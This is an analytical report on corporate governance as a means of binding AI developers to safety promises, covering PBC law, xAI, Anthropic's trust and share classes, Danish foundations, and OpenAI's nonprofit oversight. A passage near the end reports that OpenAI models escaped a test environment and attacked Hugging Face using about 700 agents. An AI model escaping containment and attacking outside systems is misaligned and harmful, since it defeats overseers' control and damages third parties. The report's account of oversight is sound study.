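To see whether a PBC charter binds a company to its safety promises, suppose the sample company is a PBC whose named benefit is "the safe development of AI", and its promise of an outside test is still only on its website. The table compares its directors' position with that of directors at an ordinary Delaware company, assuming none of them has a conflict of interest.

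| What the board does | Ordinary company | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the test because a bad launch would hurt the business | Protected | Protected |
| Waits for the test while admitting that stockholders will be worse off, even in the long run | At risk of breaching its duty | Protected |
| Considers the risks, then releases the model untested | Protected | Protected |
| Releases the model untested without looking into the risks | At risk if grossly negligent | At risk, but the standard is unclear |

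The clearest difference, shown in the second row, is that directors of an ordinary company can benefit other people only as a means of eventually benefiting stockholders. In 2010, for example, the Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defence that the founders of craigslist had adopted to preserve the website's community-service culture. A PBC's directors don't need to justify caution as good for business. This is a modest legal advantage, because a lawyer can nearly always connect safety with long-term profit.

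The third row shows why the public benefit corporation form does little to enforce the promise. A stockholder who challenged the release would have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, were uninformed or committed waste. Owning shares does not by itself give directors a conflict, and releasing a model that brings in $300 million is not waste. The board can avoid being uninformed by studying the risks first. If the directors then concluded that releasing a fairly safe model early served humanity better than waiting, a court would be very unlikely to overrule them.

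A lawsuit could be more viable if the executives released the model without asking the board, because the safe harbour protects a director's decision and the directors might not have made one. No court has ruled on this.

The remedies are also weak. Unless the charter provides otherwise, section 365 lets directors without a conflict keep their usual protection from damages even if they fail to balance interests as the statute requires. An injunction before the launch would be more useful, but someone with enough stock to sue would have to learn about the plan and persuade a judge to act within days. In the MPower case, the court refused to speed up the proceedings and ruled almost a year after the complaint, and an AI model would have been on sale for most of that time.

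A company that wanted to be bound could write a stricter charter. It could name a narrower benefit, such as "independent testing of AI models before release", which a board could hardly claim to serve by skipping the test. But the directors would still only have to balance that benefit against profit. A separate clause forbidding untested releases would be much stronger, because it would leave the directors nothing to balance. The charter could also remove the directors' protection from damages and require an outside certifier to publish a report every year. The statute allows all of these provisions but requires none of them.

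### Listed PBCs and xAI

PBCs are no longer unusual on the stock market. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade publicly or plan to soon. The insurer Lemonade listed its shares in 2020 and the eyewear company Warby Parker in 2021. Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, was already listed when it became a PBC in 2021 with its stockholders' approval. These examples show that public investors will accept the form. They offer less evidence about how it works when a company must choose between its mission and hundreds of millions of dollars, a choice that selling glasses or software rarely requires.

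The record of lawsuits is even thinner. If there was no direct case law before July 2026, no Delaware court had ordered a PBC to do more for its stated benefit. The MPower stockholders did not ask for such an order. The absence of orders may partly reflect good behaviour, but it is also what one would expect when only investors can sue and they would pay part of the cost if they won. An investor who cares about the mission, perhaps a foundation or a former employee, might be willing to pay it.

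The AI company xAI shows that a benefit corporation can neglect its obligations with little consequence. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its social and environmental impact every year and to publish a report. As written, this requirement is stricter than Delaware's.

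According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relies on reporting by CNBC, xAI never delivered the annual reports. In May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI, the company gave up its benefit status without announcing it. A year later, Musk's lawyer was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation.

A month after xAI stopped being a benefit corporation, it began running dozens of gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis. The civil rights organisation NAACP later sued, alleging violations of the Clean Air Act, which applies to every company regardless of its charter. The timing doesn't prove that the change of status led to the turbines. A benefit corporation's directors could also have approved them and defended the decision as a balance of shareholder and public interests. The missing reports are better evidence against the benefit corporation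 form, because xAI was required to produce them while it still had that status.

### Ways out

A PBC can give up its status by amending its charter, merging with another company or moving to another state. Delaware made leaving harder until 2020 by requiring the approval of two-thirds of a PBC's voting stock to drop its public benefit provisions or merge into a company without them. Becoming a PBC was just as hard, and stockholders who objected to a conversion could demand *appraisal*, in which a court sets the fair value of their shares and the company pays them in cash. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020) notes that the possible cost of these payments often discouraged companies from becoming PBCs.

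In July 2020, Delaware eliminated the two-thirds vote required to convert to or from public benefit corporation status, along with the special appraisal rights, according to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). Companies now follow the ordinary rules for charter amendments and mergers, so a simple majority is generally enough once the board agrees. Almost every other state with a similar statute still required a two-thirds vote at the time, according to Goodwin.

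The amendments probably encouraged more companies to adopt the form, but also made it less binding. Mission-minded investors now need half the votes to block an exit from PBC status, up from 34 percent, and a single stockholder with a majority can approve an exit alone once the board has proposed it. At Anthropic, the co-founders' company has such a majority on general matters. Unless the charter requires a larger vote, the main obstacle to an exit would therefore be the board, and the Class T holders elect most of its members. A PBC can restore the two-thirds requirement in its charter.

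A merger can end a PBC's mission without any debate about ending it. If the stockholders approve the sale, the business can become part of a company with no public benefit duty. The buyer can also keep the business as a PBC subsidiary for appearances, but as the only stockholder, the buyer alone would have standing to sue over the subsidiary's neglect of its purpose.

The third route is to reincorporate in a state with different rules. Morris James (2026), a Delaware law firm, describes a case in which stockholders challenged a company's move to Nevada, arguing that it favoured the people in control by making them harder to sue. A lower court let the case continue, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed and applied the business judgment rule. The case did not involve a PBC's mission, but it suggests that judges would defer to a PBC's board that chose to leave Delaware, at least if the board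 was not trying to escape a specific lawsuit.

Directors who propose any of these exits still have a duty to balance until the change takes effect. The safe harbour also covers the decision to propose an exit, so it will be hard to challenge a board that studies the question and concludes that the company can do more good as an ordinary corporation.

### Who benefits from the form

Supporters of the PBC see it mainly as legal protection for directors who choose safety. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the form allows Anthropic's board to pursue the interests of both stockholders and the people the company affects. It describes this as only the company's first step, before the trust that elects directors. On this view, it is unfair to criticise the form for not forcing a company to be careful, because it is meant to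 keep companies from being legally punished for being careful.

Critics answer that directors with three goals are not accountable for any of them, because they can always say that a failure on one served another. The MPower case gives this some support. The owners of most of the stock opposed a deal that cut the other stockholders' portion of the company by four-fifths, and the PBC safe harbour ended their case before the directors had to explain how they balanced their goals. The statute did not give students or the public the power that the stockholders lacked. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its own benefit to society.

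Directors of ordinary companies are also very hard to sue over business decisions, which weakens the critics' case. PBC stockholders do lose the right to insist on the best price in a sale, a valuable right that rarely matters in practice. Otherwise, most of the freedom that critics object to comes from the business judgment rule and would exist without the PBC statute.

After studying OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that corporate law require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. This would make particular directors responsible for safety and make it harder for a board to say it had never considered the risks. The requirement would not specify what the committee should do when safety is expensive. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public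 benefit becomes costly.

Whether a public benefit corporation (PBC) holds back a profitable model will depend mostly on who its directors are. As in an ordinary corporation, the stockholders elect the directors unless the charter gives that power to someone else, and they may vote for any reason. A board that holds back a profitable model can therefore win in court and still be voted out at the next annual meeting.

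## Purpose trusts that elect directors

A company can protect a cautious board by giving the power to elect directors to a stockholder that earns nothing from the company's profits. At Anthropic, that stockholder is the *Long-Term Benefit Trust* (LTBT), whose trustees use one special share to elect most of the directors.

### A trust with no beneficiaries

Trustees hold property that they must use as the trust's founding document directs. In a private trust, they hold it for named people, the beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees steal or neglect it. In a charitable trust, they use it for a recognised public good, such as education or the relief of poverty, and a state attorney general can take them to court. A *purpose trust* like Anthropic's has a stated purpose but no named beneficiaries. Anthropic's trust is not charitable, because its purpose includes the financial interests of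 investors, so no attorney general polices it.

Judges traditionally refused to recognise most trusts of this kind. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, an English case from the early 1800s, the court reasoned that it could control a trustee only if somebody had the right to complain, and that a trustee whom nobody could challenge would in effect be the owner. Courts made a few exceptions, mostly for graves and pets.

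Delaware changed the rule in section 3556 of title 12 of its code, which makes a trust for a noncharitable purpose valid and lets its founding document name people to enforce it. Delaware also lets a trust that holds shares last forever, while the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many other states follow, generally limits noncharitable purpose trusts to 21 years.

Whoever sets up the trust chooses who can enforce it, and may choose someone with little reason to sue. The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that its trustees can be sued by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Members of the public cannot sue. The right to sue therefore belongs to the parties whose decisions the trustees are supposed to check.

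The trustees must make sure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. Some stockholders could use their enforcement right to accuse the trustees of caring too little about profit, and others could use it to accuse them of doing nothing while the company took reckless risks. The trust's purpose is so broad that trustees who had given some thought to the subject of the accusation would probably win.

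### The trustees

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into its investment documents in 2021 and created the trust in 2023. Anthropic argued at the time that AI could do very great harm to people who have no contract with the company and so cannot bargain with it. It also argued that public benefit corporation status gives directors no incentive to weigh those people's interests, but that being elected by a disinterested trust would give them one.

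The trust has seats for five voting trustees, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. A Delaware trust institution also serves as an administrative trustee, mainly to keep the trust under Delaware law. Anthropic's board chose the first five voting trustees. Since then, the voting trustees have elected their successors to one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

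Four of the seats were filled by late October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Shah is the only one of the original five still serving. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and was the best-known AI safety researcher among the original five, left in 2024.

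Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may matter less if the trustees mostly pick directors, since former central bankers and charity executives know how to judge people. It matters more if the trustees ever have to decide for themselves whether a model is dangerous. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, called the choice of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

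The trustees may request any information or resources they reasonably need. The company can refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential data or avoid an expense far out of proportion to the benefit. It must also warn the trust before certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. An ordinary product launch does not obviously require a warning.

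Zachary Robinson, a departing trustee, wrote that he had been impressed by how well Anthropic's commitment to safety and public benefit had endured. His statement is weak evidence that the trust works, because Anthropic published it and people rarely criticise an organisation in its own announcement of their departure.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026. The table lists the terms of its five classes of stock, according to its prospectus.

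| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose | No |
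| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders needed a special share because each owns little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that the seven hold small, roughly equal stakes. Lichtenberg's figures imply that together they own about a tenth of the company, because each has around 240 million Class A shares and 847 million shares are about 5 percent. If they give away 80 percent of their stock, as they have pledged, they will own about 2 percent and still cast 50.1 percent of the general vote. Issuing new stock does not reduce their share of that vote.

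If most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then split into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. The Class T share has no end date, so the trust's influence should grow as the founders leave. KSL also notes that if the Class T share passed to someone who did not care about the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

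Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an employee who joins a competitor loses their Class E shares. These shares help determine who can overrule the trust.

### Who fills the seven board seats

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders decide the election of the other three through their Class F share. According to loops, those three in early October were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred stockholders had elected. The trust had filled three of its four seats with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

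Outsiders had trouble working out which directors the trust had chosen. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention the trust, and loops infers by elimination that the trust chose him. Another outside count included Daniela Amodei among the trust's directors. By loops's count, the trust's directors formed a majority of the sitting board for only about five weeks, from Narasimhan's appointment on April 14 to Kreps's departure on May 22.

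Anthropic describes the directors whom the trust elects as a majority of the board's "authorized members", a count that includes empty seats. If the trust leaves one of its four seats empty on a seven-seat board, it has only three of the six sitting directors, which is not a majority.

Anthropic's trust has often been slow to fill vacancies. In 2023, the company expected the trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and then a majority within four years. Two of the first trustees left in December 2023 and April 2024, and critics complained soon afterwards that the trust had not replaced either of them or filled a board seat that had become available. The trust appears to have gained the right to elect a majority by November 2024, but the directors it elected did not make up a majority of the board until April 2026.

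A delay in electing a director may have an innocent explanation. Few people have the right experience and no conflicting interests, and a badly chosen director could do more harm than a vacant seat. But a delay weakens the trust more than it would an ordinary stockholder, because almost all of the trust's power comes through the directors it has elected.

### Who can overrule the trust

The original design had three ways to change the trust's powers. First, the trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change. Second, the trustees and the directors could agree to one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a board majority. After that, the trustees would have been negotiating with their own appointees. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe", and the required supermajority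 was to grow as the trust gained power.

For years, outsiders knew the size of the supermajority only from the company's charter. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI to check its entries against documents, the threshold was 75 percent of the voting power until November 2025, excluding the trust's own stock and nonvoting preferred stock. An alternative route depended on majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. In November 2025, according to the site's *Source Check*, the threshold rose to 85 percent, and the alternative route came to depend on 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock.

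Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026, and loops found nothing in the amended version that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. The charter also mentioned a voting agreement that the trust had signed, and loops worried that it might dictate how the trust chose directors. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

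The trust agreement became public four days later. According to Rijo, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus, as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders' 50.1 percent is not enough alone, because Class F does not vote on the directors whom the trust elects. The 75 and 85 percent thresholds predate Classes E and F, so they do not show what votes an override now requires.

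The listing therefore changed who poses a threat to the trust. Early critics imagined Amazon and Google joining forces against it, or an activist investor buying enough shares to abolish it and then replacing the managers. Amazon and Google now hold mainly nonvoting stock, and someone who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9 percent of the general vote. Even if the old 85 percent rule still applied to that vote, nobody could meet it without the founders, and the founders would need about 70 percent of the Class A votes in addition to their own. While Class F exists, the trust is fairly secure against investors but much less secure against the founders and their staff.

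### The case for a failsafe

Critics have argued that the trust may be powerless. If stockholders can remove its powers whenever it does something they strongly dislike, it cannot make the decisions it is needed for, which are the ones stockholders would not tolerate. Until October 2026, critics could add that Anthropic had not shown otherwise, because it had not published the trust's terms.

The designers reply that nobody had tried this structure before. Anthropic wrote that it was important to make the trust hard to undo, but that something like this is rarely right on the first try. Trustees might turn out to be incompetent, captured by a faction, or wrong about the risks, and they choose their own successors. Without a failsafe, only those trustees could fix the trust.

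The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows that this fear is realistic. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in charge of Ben & Jerry's social mission. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied Palestinian territory, and seven American states responded by selling pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School told Fortune that the guardians "could do whatever they wanted" regardless of the harm to Unilever, and that Unilever could not easily remove them. An investor about to put billions of dollars into a company will want some protection from guardians with that much freedom, although someone who agreed with the boycott might say that these guardians were doing their job.

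Both arguments are reasonable, so the most important question is who holds the override. Requiring the agreement of both a large majority of outside investors and an independent body would guard against bad trustees without letting managers override good ones. Anthropic's version requires the agreement of the founders and the employees, and two of the founders run the company. Founders and employees are probably better judges of AI risk than the average investor, and many of the employees joined for the mission. But a cautious trust would be more likely to obstruct their plans than anyone else's, and most of them own stock that would fall if a major release were cancelled.

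Still, the override would be hard to use quietly, because the founders would have to persuade many employees of a closely watched listed company to strip an independent trust of its powers. That might deter them in a marginal case, but it would deter them least if staff and management agreed that the trustees had made a terrible mistake.

### A vote on a release

Suppose that Anthropic had made the sample promise, and management now wants to release a new model before the outside evaluator has finished. The trustees want to stop it. The prospectus denies them any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, so they have no direct vote on the release. (The German report was more generous, describing the trust as able to block important decisions, but the powers documented elsewhere consist mainly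 of choosing directors, receiving notice and protecting its own share.)

The one exception is the trust's right, under the company's safety policy, to approve risk reports whose argument relies largely on the risks other developers already create. Management can avoid needing this approval by basing a report mainly on other arguments.

The trustees therefore need the board to intervene. It has the legal authority to hold back a product, although Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such a release. If the three founder-elected directors back management, the outcome depends on the trust's directors:

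| Trust-elected directors on the board | Their votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four | All four to hold the model | 4–3, the model is held |
| Four | Three to hold, one to release | 3–4, the release goes ahead |
| Three, with one seat empty | All three to hold | 3–3, the release goes ahead |

A tie favours management. Under the charter in force in October, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director without a conflict of interest. Even without that rule, a motion to hold the model would fail on a tied vote, and the executives could proceed. To win, the trustees need all four of their seats filled and all four directors in agreement, unless one of the other three directors votes with them.

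If one of their directors disagrees, the trustees can remove that person, but removal only turns a 3–4 defeat into a 3–3 tie, so they must also find a replacement. The legal steps can be quick because Delaware generally lets stockholders act by written consent, without a meeting, unless the charter forbids it, and the trust is the only holder of its class. But Kreps's seat was empty for more than four months, and a new director would need time to study the model before making an informed decision. Unless the trustees had a candidate ready, replacing the director would probably take weeks, while management could release the model in an afternoon. The trustees might not hear about the plan in time.

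The trustees can choose a new director who has long argued for outside testing, but that person would not have to do what the trustees wanted either.

If the board votes 4–3 to wait, the founders cannot reverse the decision alone. Their share lets them replace only the three directors who already agree with them. They would have to win over one of the trust's directors, persuade the trustees to change their minds, or join with the employees to overrule the trust. If an override required a stockholder meeting, Delaware law would require at least ten days' notice. If the override amended the charter, the board would also have to propose the amendment first, and the four directors could refuse. An override that the trust agreement allowed directly would not need the board.

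Employees could also exert pressure without a formal vote. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after its board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, and within days the board agreed to reinstate him. Such a threat works regardless of who holds the voting shares, so the trustees would have to consider it before acting.

The trustees' best opportunity to influence the company comes when they choose directors, which may be years before such a confrontation. Anthropic's own example of the trust's role, given in 2023, was making sure that leaders had an incentive to evaluate future models carefully instead of trying to be first to market. A chief executive who knows that four directors favour outside testing may never propose to skip it. This influence is hard to observe, because if nobody proposes an untested release, it is unclear whether the directors deterred it or nobody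 wanted it. The trust doesn't require the trustees to choose directors who would keep the sample promise, so nobody breaks a legal duty if they choose others.

### Patagonia and the Danish foundations

Other companies have put guardians in control of their boards. The closest American precedent is the clothing company Patagonia. In September 2022, its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all of its voting stock, 2 percent of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. They gave the nonvoting 98 percent to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the dividends on environmental causes.

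Patagonia's trust is stronger than Anthropic's because it controls every vote and so can choose the whole board. Its job is also much easier, because Patagonia has no outside investors who expect a return and might demand a failsafe. All of Patagonia's profit goes to the business or to the cause, and Anthropic could hardly have raised the many billions of dollars it needed from investors on those terms. Patagonia's arrangement is also only four years old, and the founding family still helps to guide the trust, so it has not yet had to operate without the people who created it.

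Denmark has a longer record with similar structures. Foundations control many large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. A Danish commercial foundation has no owners or members. It holds a controlling stake in a business, often through shares with extra votes, and its own board must follow the purpose in its charter. Unlike Anthropic's trust, it has a public supervisor, the Danish Business Authority.

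These foundations sometimes use their power quickly. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to a competitor in weight-loss drugs, its controlling foundation demanded a faster overhaul of the board than the directors wanted. The chair and six other independent directors agreed to leave, and stockholders elected replacements at a special meeting in November, less than a month later. The foundation had plenty of votes and a former Novo Nordisk chief executive ready to take over as chair. It acted because the business was doing badly, and nobody had asked it to give up revenue for the public's benefit.

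Studies of the Danish companies report mostly encouraging business results. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-controlled companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did no worse than others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies survived longer, carried less debt and replaced their managers less often. So an owner with no personal interest in profit does not appear to ruin a company, contrary to what some economists would have predicted.

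*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) compares foundations that control companies. It scores each foundation's board on its separation from the company, using measures such as overlap between the two boards. Companies performed better where the separation was greater. The result is a correlation, but it supports keeping trustees separate from management. Anthropic's trustees are separate in that they choose their own successors and hold no financial stake, though they must consult the chief executive about new trustees.

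Selection bias limits how much an AI company can learn from these results. Founders usually hand companies to foundations after the business has succeeded, so comparing these companies with ordinary ones partly measures how good the businesses already were. Companies that a foundation ruined may have been sold or closed before researchers began counting them. Brewers and drug companies have also profited from patience because brands and patents can earn money for decades, while an AI developer may fall behind in months. The studies measure profit, survival and debt, not how often a foundation made its company turn down a profitable product because it might hurt people who were not its customers.

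## Nonprofit control and supervision by attorneys general

Unlike Anthropic's trust, a charity has a public enforcer, the state attorney general. A nonprofit has controlled OpenAI's business since 2019, so OpenAI is the main test of whether this kind of supervision can hold an AI company to its mission.

### How charity law binds assets to a purpose

A charity has no owners. Its founding document states a purpose, and its directors must use everything it owns for that purpose. They can pay staff and trade at fair prices, but they cannot hand profits to insiders or sell them assets cheaply. If the charity closes, whatever remains goes to another charity.

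Directors cannot satisfy this duty by spending on a different charitable cause. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California nonprofit leased out its hospital and planned to spend much of the rent on clinics. The court held that the nonprofit had to keep using its assets to run a hospital, even though clinics are also charitable.

A charity usually serves the public, or a large part of it, and no single member of the public has a strong enough claim to sue, so the attorney general sues on the public's behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity", represented by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also supervises OpenAI, because California law covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business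 or hold assets there.

Unlike the founders of a purpose trust, a charity's founders cannot choose who enforces it. However, an attorney general has many other responsibilities and decides alone whether a case is worth bringing. Jennings and Bonta are also elected, so they have voters to think about.

### Who else can sue a charity

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then allowed suits by trustees and by others with a "special interest" in the trust. It did not extend this right to the general public, to protect charities from harassing lawsuits. OpenAI (2026) pointed out in a court brief that only another director, a large enough group of members or the attorney general may ask a California court to remove a nonprofit's director.

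Donors usually cannot sue, because a gift is final. Someone who gives a hospital $1,000 for its general purposes has no more legal say over the money than a stranger does. A donor who attached a condition to the gift may be able to sue. In 2005, a California court allowed a suit by a donor that had funded a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The gift's terms sent the money to another medical school if UCLA did not meet them.

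The law has since moved further in donors' favour. The *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow, said in 1959 that people who create a charitable trust cannot sue to enforce it, but the 2012 edition says they can.

A private person can also ask the attorney general for permission to sue on the state's behalf, as a *relator*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money, applied for this permission. California's attorney general refused, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

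### The nonprofit and its capped-profit company

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015. By 2017, the founders thought that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most work, would take far more capital than they could raise in donations, according to the U.S. District Court's January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

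In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could earn only a "capped return", and the nonprofit would share in the profits once the subsidiary had paid out more than $250 billion. The nonprofit then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary, so the charity's main asset became its control of the subsidiary.

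### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On paper, the nonprofit's board controlled the whole business, and no stockholder could vote its members out. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been consistently candid with it.

Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Within five days, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

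No court or attorney general forced OpenAI's board to reverse its dismissal of Sam Altman. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but the business needed its staff and Microsoft's computers, and the charity had little of value besides the business.

The board did not dismiss Altman over a particular release, and a law firm that later reviewed the events attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. The episode was therefore not a clean contest between safety and profit. For some critics, though, it settled who was in charge. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen says OpenAI has functioned as a for-profit corporation since "at least" that month.

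### The plan to end nonprofit control

In February 2022, before the boardroom dispute, Altman told Microsoft about a possible restructuring, and one of its stated objectives was to take the nonprofit out of "formal control". In December 2024, OpenAI publicly proposed an ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC) and a separate nonprofit that would give money away. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the plan, notes that the nonprofit would have had no explicit role in AI safety.

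Jennings had begun a review that October, and in April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked Bonta to act. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions". By then the company had already changed course and agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, after what Jennings's office calls "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

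The two attorneys general got this result without having to win a lawsuit. OpenAI wanted to reorganise a business that a charity controlled, and few investors would put billions of dollars into a structure that a state might later ask a court to undo.

OpenAI's restructuring, which the company calls a recapitalisation, closed on October 28, 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation (PBC) without profit caps. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent, worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The foundation also holds the company's Class N stock, which gives it the power to choose directors.

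### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta's terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with the nonprofit. Jennings obtained very similar commitments as a condition of stating that she did not object. The table summarises the main terms and how each could end.

| Term | Who can enforce it | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The Foundation, by using its stock; the attorneys general | The Foundation's board gives up the Class N stock |
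| The Foundation must approve changes to the mission, a sale of the company, and most new stock that votes on directors | The Foundation; the attorneys general | The same way |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | The Foundation, which can replace them; the attorneys general; possibly stockholders | An amendment to the company's charter |
| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The Foundation, under a contract with the company; the attorneys general | The Foundation's board narrows the committee's authority, after notifying California |
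| California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of the state | California's attorney general | Both sides agree in writing |

California's memorandum is binding in a way that a safety policy on a website is not. The parties can take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent.

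Some of the agreement's terms are weaker than the agreement as a whole. The Foundation's board may give up its Class N stock and lose the rights that depend on it. That would almost certainly count as a change of control, so California would have 21 days' notice to study the plan, with experts paid for by the Foundation. But the attorney general could stop the transaction only by persuading a court that the directors were breaching their duties to the charity.

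The most unusual term is the rule that directors may consider only the mission when deciding "safety and security issues", because the directors of a PBC normally balance its public benefit against profit. The memorandum does not define that phrase, and its lists of changes that require the Foundation's approval or notice to California do not name the rule. Deleting the rule would still contradict the memorandum's description of the company's charter, and the Foundation could replace directors who proposed deleting it.

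The agreements also give some legal weight to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles on the company's website that is separate from its certificate of incorporation. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Delaware's announcement commits the company to using these principles, while California's memorandum commits it to publishing them. Both documents refer to the Charter by its web address, and neither clearly prevents OpenAI from changing the text on that page.

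### How the terms worked in their first year

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that its requests for information had delayed others. He said he had met no resistance. His testimony is some of the best public evidence that a body outside an AI company's management can delay a release. He did not publicly say which models were delayed or why, so the delays could have been anything from a few days of paperwork to a serious dispute over a model's dangers.

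In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own systems were responsible. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation, but Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) points out that the public does not know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs.

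The models did this damage during internal testing, before any decision about release. The committee's authority covers development as well as deployment, but its members are part-time directors who depend on the company for information. The coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

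In September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the OpenAI Foundation who was not also a director of the company, so the others were supervising themselves when the Foundation supervised the company. OpenAI had until late October to add a second such director, but the two directors it appointed in July joined both boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

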